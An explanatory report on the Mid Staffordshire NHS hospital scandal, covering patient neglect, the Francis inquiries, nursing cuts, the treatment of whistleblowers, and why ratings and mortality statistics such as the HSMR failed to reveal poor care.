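# The Mid Staffordshire NHS inquiry and its implications for new technology in care homes

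## What happened at Stafford Hospital, and who investigated it?

The Mid Staffordshire scandal was the prolonged neglect of patients at Stafford Hospital, a general hospital in the English Midlands, between 2005 and 2009. The hospital was part of the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded health system. Staff left patients, many of them old and confused, unwashed, unfed and lying in soiled beds, while the bodies responsible for overseeing the hospital took no effective action. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries. The first examined the care itself and reported in February 2010. The second, a public inquiry, examined why oversight had failed and reported in February 2013 with 290 recommendations.

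Francis studied a hospital and the bodies that oversaw it. He did not study care homes or the use of sensors and robots in them, so any lessons for care homes are inferred from his findings. Care homes are places where adults, mostly older people, live and get help with things like washing, dressing and eating. Some have nurses on staff. Hospitals and care homes in England share a regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which became responsible for both health care and adult social care on 1 April 2009, a few weeks after the scandal broke.

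### The Trust and the bodies above it

An NHS trust is a public organisation, with its own board of directors, that runs one or more hospitals. The Mid Staffordshire General Hospitals NHS Trust, which ran Stafford Hospital, became the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust in February 2008. In this report, "the Trust" means both. According to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), the Trust had about 354 beds at Stafford and 115 at Cannock Chase Hospital, ten miles away. It had around 3,000 employees and served a local population of some 320,000. It was a small trust that tried to offer a wide range of specialties.

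Several organisations had a duty to oversee Stafford Hospital. Its main commissioner, the NHS term for a body that buys care for a population with public money, was the South Staffordshire Primary Care Trust, formed from four smaller bodies in October 2006. The West Midlands Strategic Health Authority, formed by a merger that July, managed the performance of trusts across the region. The Healthcare Commission, then England's health regulator, rated every trust each year and could investigate serious failings. A separate regulator, Monitor, decided which trusts should get foundation trust status, which made them more independent by letting them keep their surpluses, borrow money and leave the health authority's supervision. Mid Staffordshire gained that status on 1 February 2008. The Department of Health sat above all these bodies, and local councillors and patient groups had a right to ask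 questions.

### What patients went through

The first inquiry gives the fullest account of life on the wards. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) groups what patients and relatives told Francis under eleven headings. He was struck by how many of their accounts concerned basic nursing and how few concerned the clinical errors that people usually fear in a hospital.

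Continence was a significant concern in 22 of the 33 patients' cases that he heard in person. Patients rang for a bedpan, or for help to reach the toilet, and nobody came, so they soiled their beds and then lay in them. A daughter who sat with her mother on Ward 11 in September 2007 described hearing men in the next room ring for about twenty minutes, then shout for a nurse, then sob. A 96-year-old woman with dementia lay naked and covered in dried faeces, with her door open to passers-by, until her family arrived and fetched help. One man sat on a commode for 55 minutes, wearing only a pyjama jacket, the day before he died. Another spent fifteen hours in a chair after a nurse got him out of a soiled bed at five in the morning. Some relatives took soiled nightwear home to wash, and in one case the hospital's sheets, because they believed this was their job.

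About half of those who gave oral evidence on patients' care described problems with food and drink. Staff put meals out of reach and collected them untouched, did not help patients unwrap their cutlery, and failed to leave water at the bedside. One witness described a healthcare assistant who set a tray in front of a patient who could not move to reach it, said nothing, and took the full tray away about 15 minutes later. Patients fell when no staff were watching, and one fell repeatedly before suffering a fatal injury. Staff used the same razor on more than one patient. In 96 cases people complained about discharge, some because the hospital had sent a patient home too early or without adequate support.

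The Healthcare Commission, which had concentrated on emergency patients, found problems with their care from the moment they arrived. The accident and emergency department had too few nurses to assess people on arrival, so receptionists with no clinical training did it from a desk where they could not see the waiting room. Many patients then went to an emergency assessment unit, a large and often chaotic ward. Nurses in the bays with cardiac monitors had not been trained to read them, and the monitors were sometimes off.

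In all but one of these accounts, the patient rang a working bell and waited, sometimes for most of an hour. The exception was a woman in agony on a bedpan, whose call button lay out of reach on top of a drip. Neither the Commission nor Francis set out to judge equipment, and neither drew a lesson about alarms from these accounts, but they give reason to doubt that alarms will prevent neglect.

Some staff thought these accounts were exaggerated. A ward manager told Francis that there had been pockets of very good care which nobody was going to report. Francis acknowledged that his evidence had weaknesses. The inquiry was not a trial, he could seldom question the staff a witness described, and the medical records were often too poor to settle what had happened. The witnesses had also chosen to come forward. About 72% of the members of the public who contacted him had concerns and 28% had positive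 things to say, but these figures do not show how common bad care was among all the Trust's patients.

Francis still believed the witnesses, with good reason. Most had complained in writing before the Healthcare Commission's report made the hospital notorious, and most had never met one another. The Trust had accepted the substance of the vast majority of the complaints they made to it. The witnesses were also careful. One husband, for example, began his evidence by correcting his written statement to say that his wife had been in a soiled bed "occasionally", not "continually". The 2007 national inpatient survey, which did not depend on people coming forward, also placed the Trust in the worst fifth of the country on 39 of 62 questions. This evidence is enough to establish the general picture, though not every incident. The best-known story, that thirsty patients drank from flower vases,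 came from the press. Francis heard no direct evidence of it and declined to say whether it had happened.

### From the mortality figures to the public inquiry

In 2002 the Healthcare Commission's predecessor expressed concern about the number of nurses at the Trust and asked it to improve patients' privacy and dignity. The events that led to the inquiries began in April 2007, when Dr Foster, a firm that publishes hospital statistics, gave the Trust a standardised mortality ratio of 127, or 27% more deaths than expected for its mix of patients. Over the following months the Commission's analysts noticed high death rates for particular conditions and asked the Trust to explain them. The Trust blamed errors in its records but did not give enough detail to support the claim.

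Julie Bailey ran a café in Stafford. Her mother Bella, aged 86, went into the hospital in September 2007 for a routine hernia operation and died there eight weeks later. *Curing the NHS* (2013), an interview by the medical defence organisation MDDUS, records that Bailey slept beside the bed because the care worried her. In December 2007 she wrote to the local newspaper and founded Cure the NHS, a group of patients and bereaved relatives who wanted to know why the hospital had failed them. BBC News' *From cafe owner to campaigner* attributed the exposure of the scandal largely to her campaign. *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (Francis, 2013), written by the inquiry's chairman, credited mainly the group's persistence and partly the mortality figures.

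The statistics and local complaints led the Healthcare Commission to open a full investigation in April 2008. After the announcement, 103 patients and relatives got in touch, and all but four were critical. In May, its team was concerned enough by what it saw in the emergency department to call an urgent meeting with the chief executive, followed by a formal letter demanding action. Investigators conducted over 300 interviews, read the notes of more than 30 patients who had died, and reviewed over 1,000 documents. Their report was published in March 2009. The Trust's chair and chief executive had left in the fortnight before, and the health secretary, Alan Johnson, apologised in the House of Commons.

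Ministers thought that the Commission's investigation, with two short expert reviews of emergency care and of commissioning, was sufficient. The health minister Ben Bradshaw told Parliament in May 2009 that an earlier public inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol had been necessary because the NHS then had no independent regulator, but that it now had one, which had got to the bottom of the matter. Cure the NHS did not accept this. The argument was incomplete, because the Commission had explained what went wrong inside the hospital but was poorly placed to explain why the watchdogs, including itself, had taken so long to notice.

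In July 2009 Andy Burnham, Johnson's successor as health secretary, appointed Francis to hold the first inquiry, chiefly so that patients and families could tell their stories. Burnham refused to let it examine the commissioners and regulators. He also refused to give it statutory powers, so Francis depended on people's willingness to talk. Francis heard from 966 members of the public, 89 of them associated with Cure the NHS. Only 82 present and former staff contacted him, though letters had gone out to more than 4,000 people. He took oral evidence from 113 witnesses between 2 November and 22 December 2009.

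Francis heard evidence in private because he thought he would learn more that way. Cure the NHS objected, arguing that victims were entitled to see managers answer for what they had done. Nurses had told Francis that they feared colleagues and managers, and some would say so only at home or elsewhere away from the inquiry's offices. In public hearings, patients would also have had to describe intimate and distressing things in front of strangers. He published summaries of the evidence and let observers attend when the witness agreed. Many witnesses did not agree, including some members of Cure the NHS, which tends to support his decision. Every member of staff he invited came except the former chief executive, Martin Yeates, who was medically unfit.

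The report of the first inquiry, in February 2010, recommended an independent examination of the outside bodies responsible for overseeing the Trust. Burnham accepted this and asked Francis to chair the second inquiry too. After the general election in May, the new health secretary, Andrew Lansley, made it a statutory inquiry, with the power to compel witnesses. It examined how the commissioning, supervisory and regulatory bodies had monitored the Trust between January 2005 and March 2009, and why nobody had identified the problems sooner. Francis drew on over 250 witnesses and more than a million pages of documents, and his 2013 report ran to 1,782 pages. It has chapters on the Trust, the primary care trusts, the regulators, the Health and Safety Executive and the Department of Health. Because it focused on oversight, it contains much less about patients' experiences than the 2010 report,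 and Francis advised people who wanted a full understanding to read both.

### What the inquiries could decide, and whom they blamed

A public inquiry in Britain has witnesses, lawyers and documents, as a court does, but it cannot convict anyone or award damages. Section 2 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* forbids an inquiry panel to rule on any person's civil or criminal liability, but the panel must not hold back merely because others may infer liability from the facts it finds. According to the official notes to the Act, inquiries aim to restore public confidence by investigating the facts and to make recommendations that prevent a recurrence. The recommendations are not binding, and the law firm Pinsent Masons explains that it is up to the government or another relevant body to carry them out.

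The law thus stopped Francis from declaring anyone guilty, but he severely criticised the Trust's board in both reports and held it primarily responsible for the suffering. He would not blame particular individuals for the disaster, and the argument for that changed between the two inquiries.

In 2010, Francis's main reason for not blaming individuals was fairness. The people he might have blamed were not present or represented throughout the proceedings, and had no proper chance to answer the charges against them. He also thought an inquiry that set out to apportion blame would have learned less, because witnesses would have become defensive. By 2013 he had a further reason. In *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report* (2013), he observed that the usual response to an NHS disaster had been to sack people or reorganise the service, and said that scapegoats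 would not cure what was wrong. So many bodies had failed at once, each assuming that another was keeping watch, that removing a few people would have left the same habits in place.

Some of those who approached the first inquiry wanted individuals held to account, and Francis shared their discontent on one point. The trust's chair had left at the request of Monitor's chair, and its chief executive had left under terms negotiated with the board, but nobody had determined whether either had met the standards of the job. A doctor in a comparable position would have faced a professional regulator, and Francis thought it unsatisfactory that no such process existed for the people who ran a hospital.

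## Why did the hospital's leaders and staff let poor care continue?

Francis held the Trust's board primarily responsible, but he did not think the directors had set out to neglect anyone. In his account, a shortage of money and the ambition to become a foundation trust led the board to cut nursing posts on wards that were already short of staff. Staff who could not do the job properly then got used to doing it badly. The evidence for the cuts comes largely from letters, accounts and minutes written at the time, but to decide how people's attitudes had changed, Francis had to judge evidence that was mostly witnesses' memories.

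### Cutting posts to balance the books

The Trust was in trouble before Toni Brisby became chair in 2004 and Martin Yeates became chief executive in 2005. People had described it to Brisby as a "disaster area". Yeates inherited a large deficit and, by his account, no working system for checking the quality of care. Money was short across the NHS, which ended 2005/06 with a net deficit of £547 million. Peter Bell, a non-executive director (a board member with no management job in the hospital), noticed that a nearby trust's board had gone because of the trust's finances. He thought he and his colleagues would probably have to go too if they could not show they were in control.

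For 2006/07 the Trust forecast a deficit of £10 million unless it acted. It planned to cut its costs by 8%, the highest figure in the West Midlands, where the average was 5%. The finance director told the public inquiry that managers set a target of cutting 170 full-time-equivalent posts by dividing the money they had to save by the average cost of an employee. "It was as crude and unscientific as that," he said. He agreed that the real reduction was about 370 posts, because the Trust was also leaving some 200 vacancies unfilled. Between March and September 2006 the number of funded posts fell by about 259, or 10.4%. The number of employees fell by only 5%, presumably because many of the posts were already empty.

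The savings plan was in place at the start of 2006/07, although Francis's 2010 summary dated the financial crisis to the end of that year. On 5 April 2006 a member of the public, Robin Bastin, told a board meeting that local people expected most of the redundancies to fall on clinical staff. He did not believe the board's assurance that patients would not suffer. Yeates replied that two-thirds of the job cuts would come from management and support services and the rest from ancillary services. The next day he sent the health authority a plan that seems to contradict this, with £2.245 million of the savings coming from front-line posts and £2.202 million from back-office posts.

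Francis concluded that the Trust had not assessed the risk of the cuts to patients by the time of that meeting, and he found no evidence that it did so before the director of nursing, Jan Harry, left in June. For his first inquiry he had seen a document labelled a risk assessment, but he considered it superficial and inadequate. Managers had started with the sum to be saved, worked out how many posts to cut and only then considered the consequences. They should have started by asking how many nurses the wards needed to be safe. Harry had told the board in August 2005 that nursing vacancies were taking their toll, so the directors had some reason to ask about the risk. Bell said later that he might have insisted on a safe minimum number of nurses if he had known about the history of understaffing.

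At the same time, the Trust was merging its wards into three large floors, one surgical and two medical. The managers behind the scheme denied that its purpose was to save money, although their proposal emphasised the savings. Francis found no evidence that anyone had assessed the risks of the surgical floor. The plan for the medical floors included more healthcare assistants, who are not registered nurses, than nurses. Francis could not find a board minute approving this. The executive directors disagreed about who had made the decision, and the only nurse on the board disowned it.

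### Waiting for foundation trust status

The Trust wanted the independence that came with foundation trust status, and the board also hoped that applying would improve how the hospital was run. In 2002 inspectors had reported that the Trust lacked effective clinical governance, the system by which a hospital checks its own care and corrects mistakes. According to Francis, Brisby knew this and thought that applying would prompt improvement. Dr Suarez, the medical director, told the public inquiry that when the Trust decided to apply, "We knew that we did not have the appropriate systems". Some of her colleagues thought that the Trust should put the systems in place before applying, but she disagreed, and she kept her concerns from Monitor's assessors.

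The Trust's bid for foundation trust status gave managers a reason to put off complaints. When Verghese Cheeran David, a consultant surgeon, objected to the new surgical floors, he was told things would improve once the Trust had its new status. Kath Fox of the union UNISON said managers were going to balance the books to get it "come hell or high water".

The most serious delay was in fixing a shortage of nurses. Helen Moss, who became director of nursing in December 2006, recognised by March 2007 that the Trust had too few. In April she proposed a review of their numbers and skills. The board received the results on 31 March 2008, two months after the Trust became a foundation trust. The wards were short of about 120 full-time nurses, nearly 13% of the nursing establishment. Only 40% of the nursing staff were qualified nurses, and the reviewers wanted 60%. They asked for £1.7 million immediately,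 about half the cost of filling the gap. The board agreed to £1.15 million in a private session and added £0.7 million in May. The Trust did not reach the recommended number of nurses until around the beginning of 2011.

Moss denied that anyone had deliberately held the review back until after December 2007, when Monitor interviewed the board as part of its assessment. But she said there had been "no hurry" for the board to see it because the investment it called for was so large, an impression she got from Yeates. Yeates said he had wanted a thorough review, not a knee-jerk reaction. Francis did not find enough evidence of a deliberate delay, but he concluded that the board had moved slowly because it was putting its accounts in order for the application, and that Monitor got a misleading picture of the Trust's finances as a result. The minutes establish the dates and sums. The motive is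 inferred, but the inference is reasonable because Moss herself attributed the lack of hurry to the cost.

It is harder to show how much of the neglect the cuts caused. Between January and March 2007, staff filed 88 incident reports that gave staffing as a factor, about one a day. In one report from the period Francis examined, the only qualified nurse on a ward listed eleven bed baths, four blood transfusions and three discharges, and wrote that she could not give patients the care they needed. Directors seldom saw reports like hers in full, because they received summaries of the main themes. But the problems began before 2006. In a 2003 survey of emergency patients, the Trust was in the worst fifth of the country on 14 of 34 questions. The 2005 inpatient survey put it in the worst fifth both for having enough nurses and for how quickly staff answered the call button. So the cuts cannot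 have started the neglect, and the evidence better fits Francis's view that they aggravated a chronic shortage.

### Why staff did not stop it

Many staff did object. Dr Daggett, a consultant physician, wrote to managers from 2001 to 2008 about nursing shortages, too few doctors and poor care for emergency patients. Managers usually replied courteously, but they always defended the Trust's position. When Sue Adams, a nurse manager, questioned the reorganisation of the wards, Harry told her that people above them had made the decision, that she was only a ward sister and that she should be positive about it. Adrian Legan, an officer of the Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' union, warned managers in June 2006 of "short term saving and long term risks". In the 2006 national staff survey, 47% of respondents at the Trust said they would not want to be patients in their own hospital. The minutes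 of the next meeting between managers and unions mentioned only the favourable results.

The consultants, the hospital's most senior doctors, were best placed to insist on better care, but several told the public inquiry that they had given up. Their committee was only advisory, and low attendance weakened it further. Yeates came to its meetings, but according to Daggett nobody raised problems until Yeates had left the room. Some consultants were also managers, and Daggett thought this made argument harder, since a consultant might challenge a colleague in a committee and need his help with a sick patient a few hours later.

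David saw emergency department staff give poor care to a retired consultant who had been his colleague for 25 years. He raised it with Yeates, who again told him that things would improve with foundation trust status, and he did not pursue it further. He explained that he was close to retirement, that most of his patients were day cases, and that there had been veiled threats that troublemakers might lose their chance of extra pay awards. He said he had taken "the path of least resistance".

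Several witnesses called Yeates's style dictatorial, but one episode suggests that he would sometimes listen. In mid-2008 Chris Turner, a trainee doctor in the emergency department, challenged him at a meeting about the mix of qualified and unqualified staff. Yeates seemed angry, but afterwards he approached Turner in a friendly way, found the department another consultant and promoted Turner to acting consultant. Perhaps the consultants could have achieved more by pushing harder. But by then the Healthcare Commission was investigating the hospital and had interviewed Turner, which may have emboldened Turner and influenced Yeates.

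Nurses had less protection. In 2007 Helene Donnelly, a staff nurse in the emergency department, reported poor care and the falsifying of records to make it look as though the department was meeting its target of dealing with patients within four hours. She had hesitated, partly because nobody had responded to her incident forms. The Trust investigated, but it left recognisable interview invitations in nurses' pigeonholes, and witnesses had to leave their shifts in front of colleagues to be interviewed. The sisters she had accused then returned to the department, and the director of operations, who apparently did not know about the investigation, publicly called them the "A-team".

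The Trust had no complete record of the disciplinary process, and Francis found no formal decision on whether Donnelly's allegations were true. Colleagues threatened her. One followed her into the toilets, locked the door and demanded to know whether Donnelly was going to say anything about her. After night shifts a parent or her husband had to collect her because she was afraid to walk to her car. She turned to Legan for support without knowing that he had also helped the nurses she had accused. He advised her to keep her head down. She left a few months later, and other nurses told her that the way she was treated had deterred them from speaking up.

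Legan's part is uncomfortable because he had opposed the staff cuts the year before. A union has a duty to represent members on both sides of a dispute, but Legan did not tell Donnelly that he was doing so. The Trust had a written policy on protecting whistleblowers, and for part of this period the finance director was the executive responsible for it.

### What the inquiry meant by "culture"

Francis called much of this "culture", meaning attitudes and habits that had spread through the Trust rather than the faults of particular people. In 2010 he listed ten features of it: the attitudes of patients and staff (patients were reluctant to insist on care, and some staff were indifferent to them), bullying, the priority given to targets, consultants' disengagement from management, low morale, isolation from the rest of the NHS, lack of openness, acceptance of poor conduct, reliance on favourable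 outside assessments, and denial. His 2013 report kept this diagnosis and put most weight on tolerance of poor standards, the focus on finance and targets, denial and isolation.

The evidence clearly shows some of these features. When Turner arrived from another hospital and asked about the national guidance on head injuries, he was told, "We don't believe in them". Antony Sumara, who became chief executive after the scandal broke, went to an executive meeting the day after he arrived. The agenda covered the state of the football pitch but none of the hospital's major failings.

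The case of John Moore-Robinson shows the Trust's lack of openness. In April 2006 a junior doctor in the emergency department sent him home after a mountain bike accident, although he could not walk. He died the next day from a ruptured spleen. The department's senior consultant wrote a report for the coroner, the official who investigates unexpected deaths, saying that proper assessment might have saved him. A lawyer for the Trust asked the consultant to remove that passage, citing the family's distress and adverse publicity. He eventually did, but the Trust did not send the coroner either version before the inquest. The family learned of the report only during the first inquiry. When the coroner saw it, he doubted that it would have changed his conclusions, but said it would have helped him write a more focused letter to the Trust about preventing similar deaths.

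Brisby disputed the overall account of poor care. She told the public inquiry that the patients' stories and the Healthcare Commission's findings had not had enough critical scrutiny, and that many professionals had failed to spot the problems. Francis had some sympathy for her but did not accept this, because independent reviewers working only from the medical records had found substandard care in a significant majority of the cases they examined.

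The hospital's culture explains less than the list of ten features suggests, although the academic paper *Cultures of caring* describes the 2013 report as overwhelmingly a comment on that culture. Several of the features look like results of the Trust's problems as well as causes. Morale was low partly because managers had cut posts, and nurses were afraid partly because they had seen what happened to Donnelly. Saying that staff tolerated poor care because of a culture of tolerance explains little. Turner's account is more helpful. He thought that conditions in the emergency department had worsened so gradually that staff did not realise how far standards had slipped, and that they would have objected strongly if it had happened overnight.

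The inquiry's recommendations on culture were also vague. The article *Will prescriptions for cultural change improve the NHS?* calls them "somewhat aspirational and broad brush" and faults them for making little use of existing research on how cultures change.

### Did nurses lack compassion, or time?

Much of the public debate was about whether nurses had stopped caring. Francis thought some had. He attributed a few cases of patients left in soiled beds to staff who seemed uncaring, and more to wards with too few staff for so many old and confused patients. He also blamed staff shortages most often for problems with food and drink, though sometimes staff were there and did not seem to care enough.

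John Paley, a philosopher who writes about nursing, argued in two papers published in 2013 and 2014 that a lack of compassion was the wrong diagnosis, because social psychology shows that overloaded people fail to notice that others need help, however decent they are. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Nothing suggests that the hurried students were worse people. If Paley is right, choosing kinder recruits would have done little for Stafford's patients, because kind people would have behaved the same way on the same wards.

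Turner's evidence supports part of this. He saw staff come in unpaid on their days off and work many hours of overtime, and he blamed the poor care on a shortage of staff.

Fiona Timmins and Jan de Vries replied to Paley that nurses are not bystanders. The students in the experiment had no responsibility for the man in the doorway, whereas a nurse's job is to look for people who need help. Many nurses at Stafford also noticed problems, since they filed a report about staffing nearly every day. A nurse may know that her ward is short-staffed and still miss a patient's untouched meal, so the reports do not refute Paley. But staff probably heard the patients who rang for twenty minutes and then shouted, and were busy with someone else or had stopped responding. Overload does not excuse the threats against Donnelly either.

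Research from other places suggests that workload matters, but not how much. Reader and Gillespie (2013), in *Patient neglect in healthcare institutions*, reviewed ten research articles and four government reports, including Francis's first. They distinguished failures to meet an objective standard, such as not washing a patient, from behaviour that makes people believe staff do not care, such as ignoring a request for help. Eight of the fourteen identified heavy workloads or too few staff among the causes on the ward. Institutional causes included low morale, poor leadership and managers who ignored warnings. Few causes were purely personal. The closest were burnout, bad relations with patients and the labelling of some patients as difficult, and even burnout depends heavily on working conditions.

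The studies in the review were weak, as Reader and Gillespie acknowledged. Most were surveys or interviews, and none could show what caused a particular act of neglect. People also report their own conduct unreliably. In a survey of 616 nursing staff in Norwegian nursing homes, 4% admitted delaying care for longer than necessary, but 15% said they had seen colleagues do it. This gap is consistent with Paley's explanation that busy people overlook their own lapses, but staff may also have noticed their lapses and preferred not to admit them.

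Staff may also care about patients but have too narrow an idea of what caring involves. For *The meaning of dignified care*, Kinnear, Williams and Victor (2014) held 48 interviews and eight focus groups with health and social care professionals at four NHS trusts. Most described dignified care in terms of respect, safety and treating people as individuals. They seldom mentioned hands-on help such as feeding patients or taking them to the toilet, the help Stafford's patients had most often gone without. The interviews date from 2012, so they cannot show how Stafford's nurses thought five years earlier, but they are a reason to doubt that teaching compassion in general terms would have led staff to help more patients to the toilet.

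## Why did so many ratings, figures and inspections fail to raise the alarm?

Information about poor care at Stafford did reach the people who oversaw the hospital. A chapter of about ninety pages in Francis's 2013 report lists the warnings year by year, starting in 2001. Some were ambiguous, and good results often arrived alongside bad ones. But the people who received the warnings usually had reason to think the problem lay in management, money or record-keeping, or that another organisation was dealing with it.

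### Outside reviews and ratings

An early warning came in May 2003, when a team of health professionals visited Stafford to compare its care of critically ill children with minimum standards for the West Midlands. Nine days later the review's director, Jane Eminson, wrote to the Trust about an immediate risk to safety, because nobody assessed how urgent a child's case was when the family brought the child to the emergency department themselves. According to the full report in July, only one nurse in the department had the required training in life support for children, and staff had so little confidence in the Trust's incident reporting that some seemed to have stopped filling in the forms.

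The organisers did not send Eminson's letter to the local primary care trust, because they wanted to give the hospital the chance to put things right first, but the primary care trust and the regional health authority received the full report. Francis found no sign that the reviewers checked whether the Trust had carried out its action plan. The health authority was still asking about progress in 2004. According to its notes of a meeting that year, Jan Harry, then the director of nursing, said that some of the issues had "no resonance" with her. Harry told the public inquiry that she had meant a different review, of cancer services, but Francis thought the context showed otherwise. The authority's former chair said that NHS trusts generally carried out their action plans, and that his colleagues put the Trust's lapse down to weak leadership.

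Officials reached much the same conclusion when the Trust's star rating fell. Every NHS trust then received an annual rating of zero to three stars, and the Trust went from three in 2003 to none in July 2004. This time the chair resigned, the health authority began to review whether the executives were up to the job, and the health minister John Hutton was briefed. But the rating had fallen because of long waits for treatment and a financial deficit, so officials worked on those. Francis observed that it does not seem to have occurred to anyone that a trust with these problems might also be giving unsafe care. Officials could also take some comfort from the Trust's place in the top band for "clinical focus" that year. That score came from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handles negligence claims against hospitals and had assessed how the Trust managed risk.

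The Healthcare Commission then replaced the stars with an annual health check, which rated each trust on the quality of its services and its use of resources. The Trust was "fair" on both for 2005/06, "fair" on quality and "good" on resources for 2006/07, and "good" on both for 2007/08. The Commission published the 2007/08 ratings in October 2008, five months after its own investigators had demanded urgent action in the emergency department. Because the investigation was still under way, the Commission had relied largely on the Trust's self-assessment, and it noted on its website that it would look at the rating again.

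Trusts also declared each year whether they met the NHS-wide core standards. The Trust's score for 2006/07 was "fully met". Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) pointed out that managers are less likely to find signs of failure in their own hospital when finding them could jeopardise its bid for foundation trust status. The primary care trust had few measures of quality of its own and relied partly on the health check, so some of the evidence it treated as independent was the hospital's own assessment.

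### What patients and staff were reporting

While the ratings improved, the results of the national inpatient survey got worse. The Trust was in the worst fifth of the country on three questions in 2005, 13 of 58 in 2006 and 39 of 62 in 2007. The Healthcare Commission ran both the survey and the ratings, so it held both sets of results.

In May 2008 the Trust commissioned its own survey from the polling firm Ipsos MORI. Interviewers put four questions to patients who were still in the hospital, and 94% rated their care excellent, good or fairly good. A report to the hospital management board then stated that 99% of inpatients felt that patients were treated with respect and dignity, but its detailed results gave 76% for "most of the time". Patients may also be reluctant to criticise staff they still depend on, which is a reason to trust the national survey more.

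Complaints were more specific, but the details did not reach the directors. Reports to the board grouped complaints about things like soiled beds and ignored call bells under headings such as "communication" or "quality of care", where the Commission thought they were effectively lost. The committee that oversaw the medical wards discussed how many complaints there were and how quickly the Trust had answered them, but not what they were about. The Commission also had some of this evidence, because it reviewed complaints that trusts had failed to settle. It upheld a complaint about nutrition, falls and pressure sores on Ward 11 that it had received in the summer of 2005. It upheld another about a patient on the same ward in the winter of 2006/07, and made 15 recommendations.

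Staff were reporting problems on the same wards. Between April 2005 and August 2008, 37% of the problems staff reported on the three worst medical wards were about too few staff or staff without the right skills. In the emergency department, a doctor who regularly filled in incident forms called the system a "black hole". In October 2005, staff there gave penicillin to a patient who was allergic to it, and the same mistake happened again in January 2007. Managers kept a risk register, a list of known dangers, but some items stayed on it for months. Faulty heart monitors on the coronary unit were due to go back on the register in July 2007, and the problem was still unresolved over a year later. It seems that the hospital had come to record dangers instead of removing them.

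The Trust's own audits also failed to raise the alarm. In July 2006 an audit of the emergency assessment unit found that 39% of prescriptions were incorrect. A second audit in June 2007 found missing or incorrect details on 29%, and a third in January 2008 found that 14% of drug charts did not record allergies. An audit of 38 patients on Ward 10 in January 2008 found that 55% had pressure damage, and only four had arrived with it. For one year nobody led the Trust's clinical audit, and the group responsible for it did not meet.

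Incident reports also went to the National Patient Safety Agency, which collected them from across the NHS to find hazards that many hospitals shared. It was not set up to identify a failing hospital, and it played no part in discovering this one. Francis attributed the discovery to the patients' campaign and the mortality figures.

### What the mortality ratio measures

The hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) is the work of Brian Jarman, a professor at Imperial College London, whose research unit shares the name Dr Foster with the firm that publishes the results. The formula is:

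HSMR = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × 100

Observed deaths are those that occurred in the hospital. Expected deaths are the sum of each patient's risk of dying, which a statistical model estimates from their age, diagnosis, other illnesses, deprivation and type of admission. A hospital with as many deaths as the model predicts has an HSMR of 100. If 100 patients each have a 5% risk, five deaths are expected, and if seven of them die the HSMR is 140. The calculation covers 56 groups of diagnoses, which account for about 80% of hospital deaths in England.

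Jarman gave the first inquiry his figures for the Trust. In 2006/07 it admitted 16,569 patients in these groups, and 870 died. The model predicted 683 deaths. Dividing 870 by 683 gives 1.274, so the HSMR was 127. The margin of error ran from 119 to 136, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. (The 127 that the newspapers published in April 2007 was for the year before, which Jarman's later figures put at 124.)

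The ratio depends heavily on how patients' illnesses are recorded. In 2007/08 deaths rose to 947, yet the HSMR fell to 116 because the number of expected deaths jumped from 683 to 813, even though there were slightly fewer admissions. The model takes each patient's illnesses from codes that clerks enter from the medical notes. If the clerks leave out heart failure or diabetes, the patient looks healthier than they were and the expected number of deaths comes out too low. The Trust recruited a new coding manager in July 2007, and better coding probably explains part of the jump, though this comparison does not appear in Jarman's table or in Francis's discussion of it. If 813 deaths had been expected in 2006/07, the HSMR that year would have been 107.

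Managers were partly right to blame the coding. Auditors who checked 300 episodes of care from the summer of 2007 found that only 71.7% of main diagnoses and 59.9% of secondary diagnoses had the right code, which put the Trust in the worst quarter of the country. But coding could not fully explain the high death rates. The Healthcare Commission also compared the raw death rates of emergency patients, which do not depend on codes, and found that the Trust's were significantly high in all three years it examined. It eventually had 11 alerts about high death rates at the Trust, covering a wide range of conditions, and calculated that the probability of so many false alarms at one trust was no more than one in a thousand.

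### Blaming the coding

The Trust had the means to look into its death rates early. In February 2006 it bought Dr Foster's monitoring software, which sent it monthly alerts. Staff opened the software 52 times that March, but averaged about eight times a month over the period to March 2008. The minutes of a clinical governance meeting in January 2007 described the death rate as "still phenomenal", in connection with the day of the week patients were admitted, and a doctor agreed to look at weekends.

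When the newspapers published the figure of 127 in April, the medical director, Dr Suarez, told colleagues within a week that coding was thought to be the cause. In June the director of nursing, Helen Moss, gave the board a report comparing the Trust's raw death rate, 1.3% of all patients, with a national range of 1.5% to 3.0%. She concluded that there were no obvious major underlying problems. Jarman told the public inquiry that this comparison was invalid because it did not adjust for the kinds of patients a hospital treats. Most deaths are among emergency patients, and the Trust's raw death rate for unplanned admissions was 30% above the national average that year. He also thought the 1.3% figure should have been 1.9%.

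For the same report, staff reviewed the notes of nine patients whose deaths were recorded under fainting and six under abdominal pain, and changed the code in 12 of the 15 cases. They checked whether the clerks had recorded the right diagnosis but did not consider whether better care might have saved the patient.

In August 2007 the Trust set up a group of consultants to review deaths. The group judged 34 of the 35 deaths in two weeks of October to be "predictable". The Commission's clinical advisers chose eight of these cases and reviewed the notes. They agreed that two of the deaths were predictable, and found substandard care of some kind in all eight. One set of notes contained a complaint from relatives that the patient had spent four hours in a soiled bed. The Trust's group had recorded no "care issues". It had no clear criteria for calling a death predictable, and had not kept the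 original forms.

The published ratios, which implied about 2,000 unexplained deaths a year in West Midlands hospitals, at first alarmed the health authority. Officials met the Trust on 16 May 2007 and were reassured by its presentation. They then commissioned a study from Richard Lilford and Mohammed Mohammed of Birmingham University, who had argued in 2004 that outside bodies should not use such figures to judge hospitals. Francis found no evidence that the authority chose them for this reason, but nearly all the questions it agreed with them for the study were about the statistics. He compared the authority to the owner of a nuclear power station who hears of a possible radiation leak and starts by challenging the informant.

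The doubts about the mortality ratio had some basis. Lilford and Mohammed's study, finished in 2008, concluded that the method was prone to bias and that it was not credible to treat differences in the ratio as differences in the quality of care. The Department of Health had warned against relying on a single measure, and Dr Foster's own head of sales wrote to the Trust in June 2007 to suggest weak coding as a possible explanation. Three other hospital trusts in the region had higher ratios than Mid Staffordshire that year, including George Eliot Hospital at 143.

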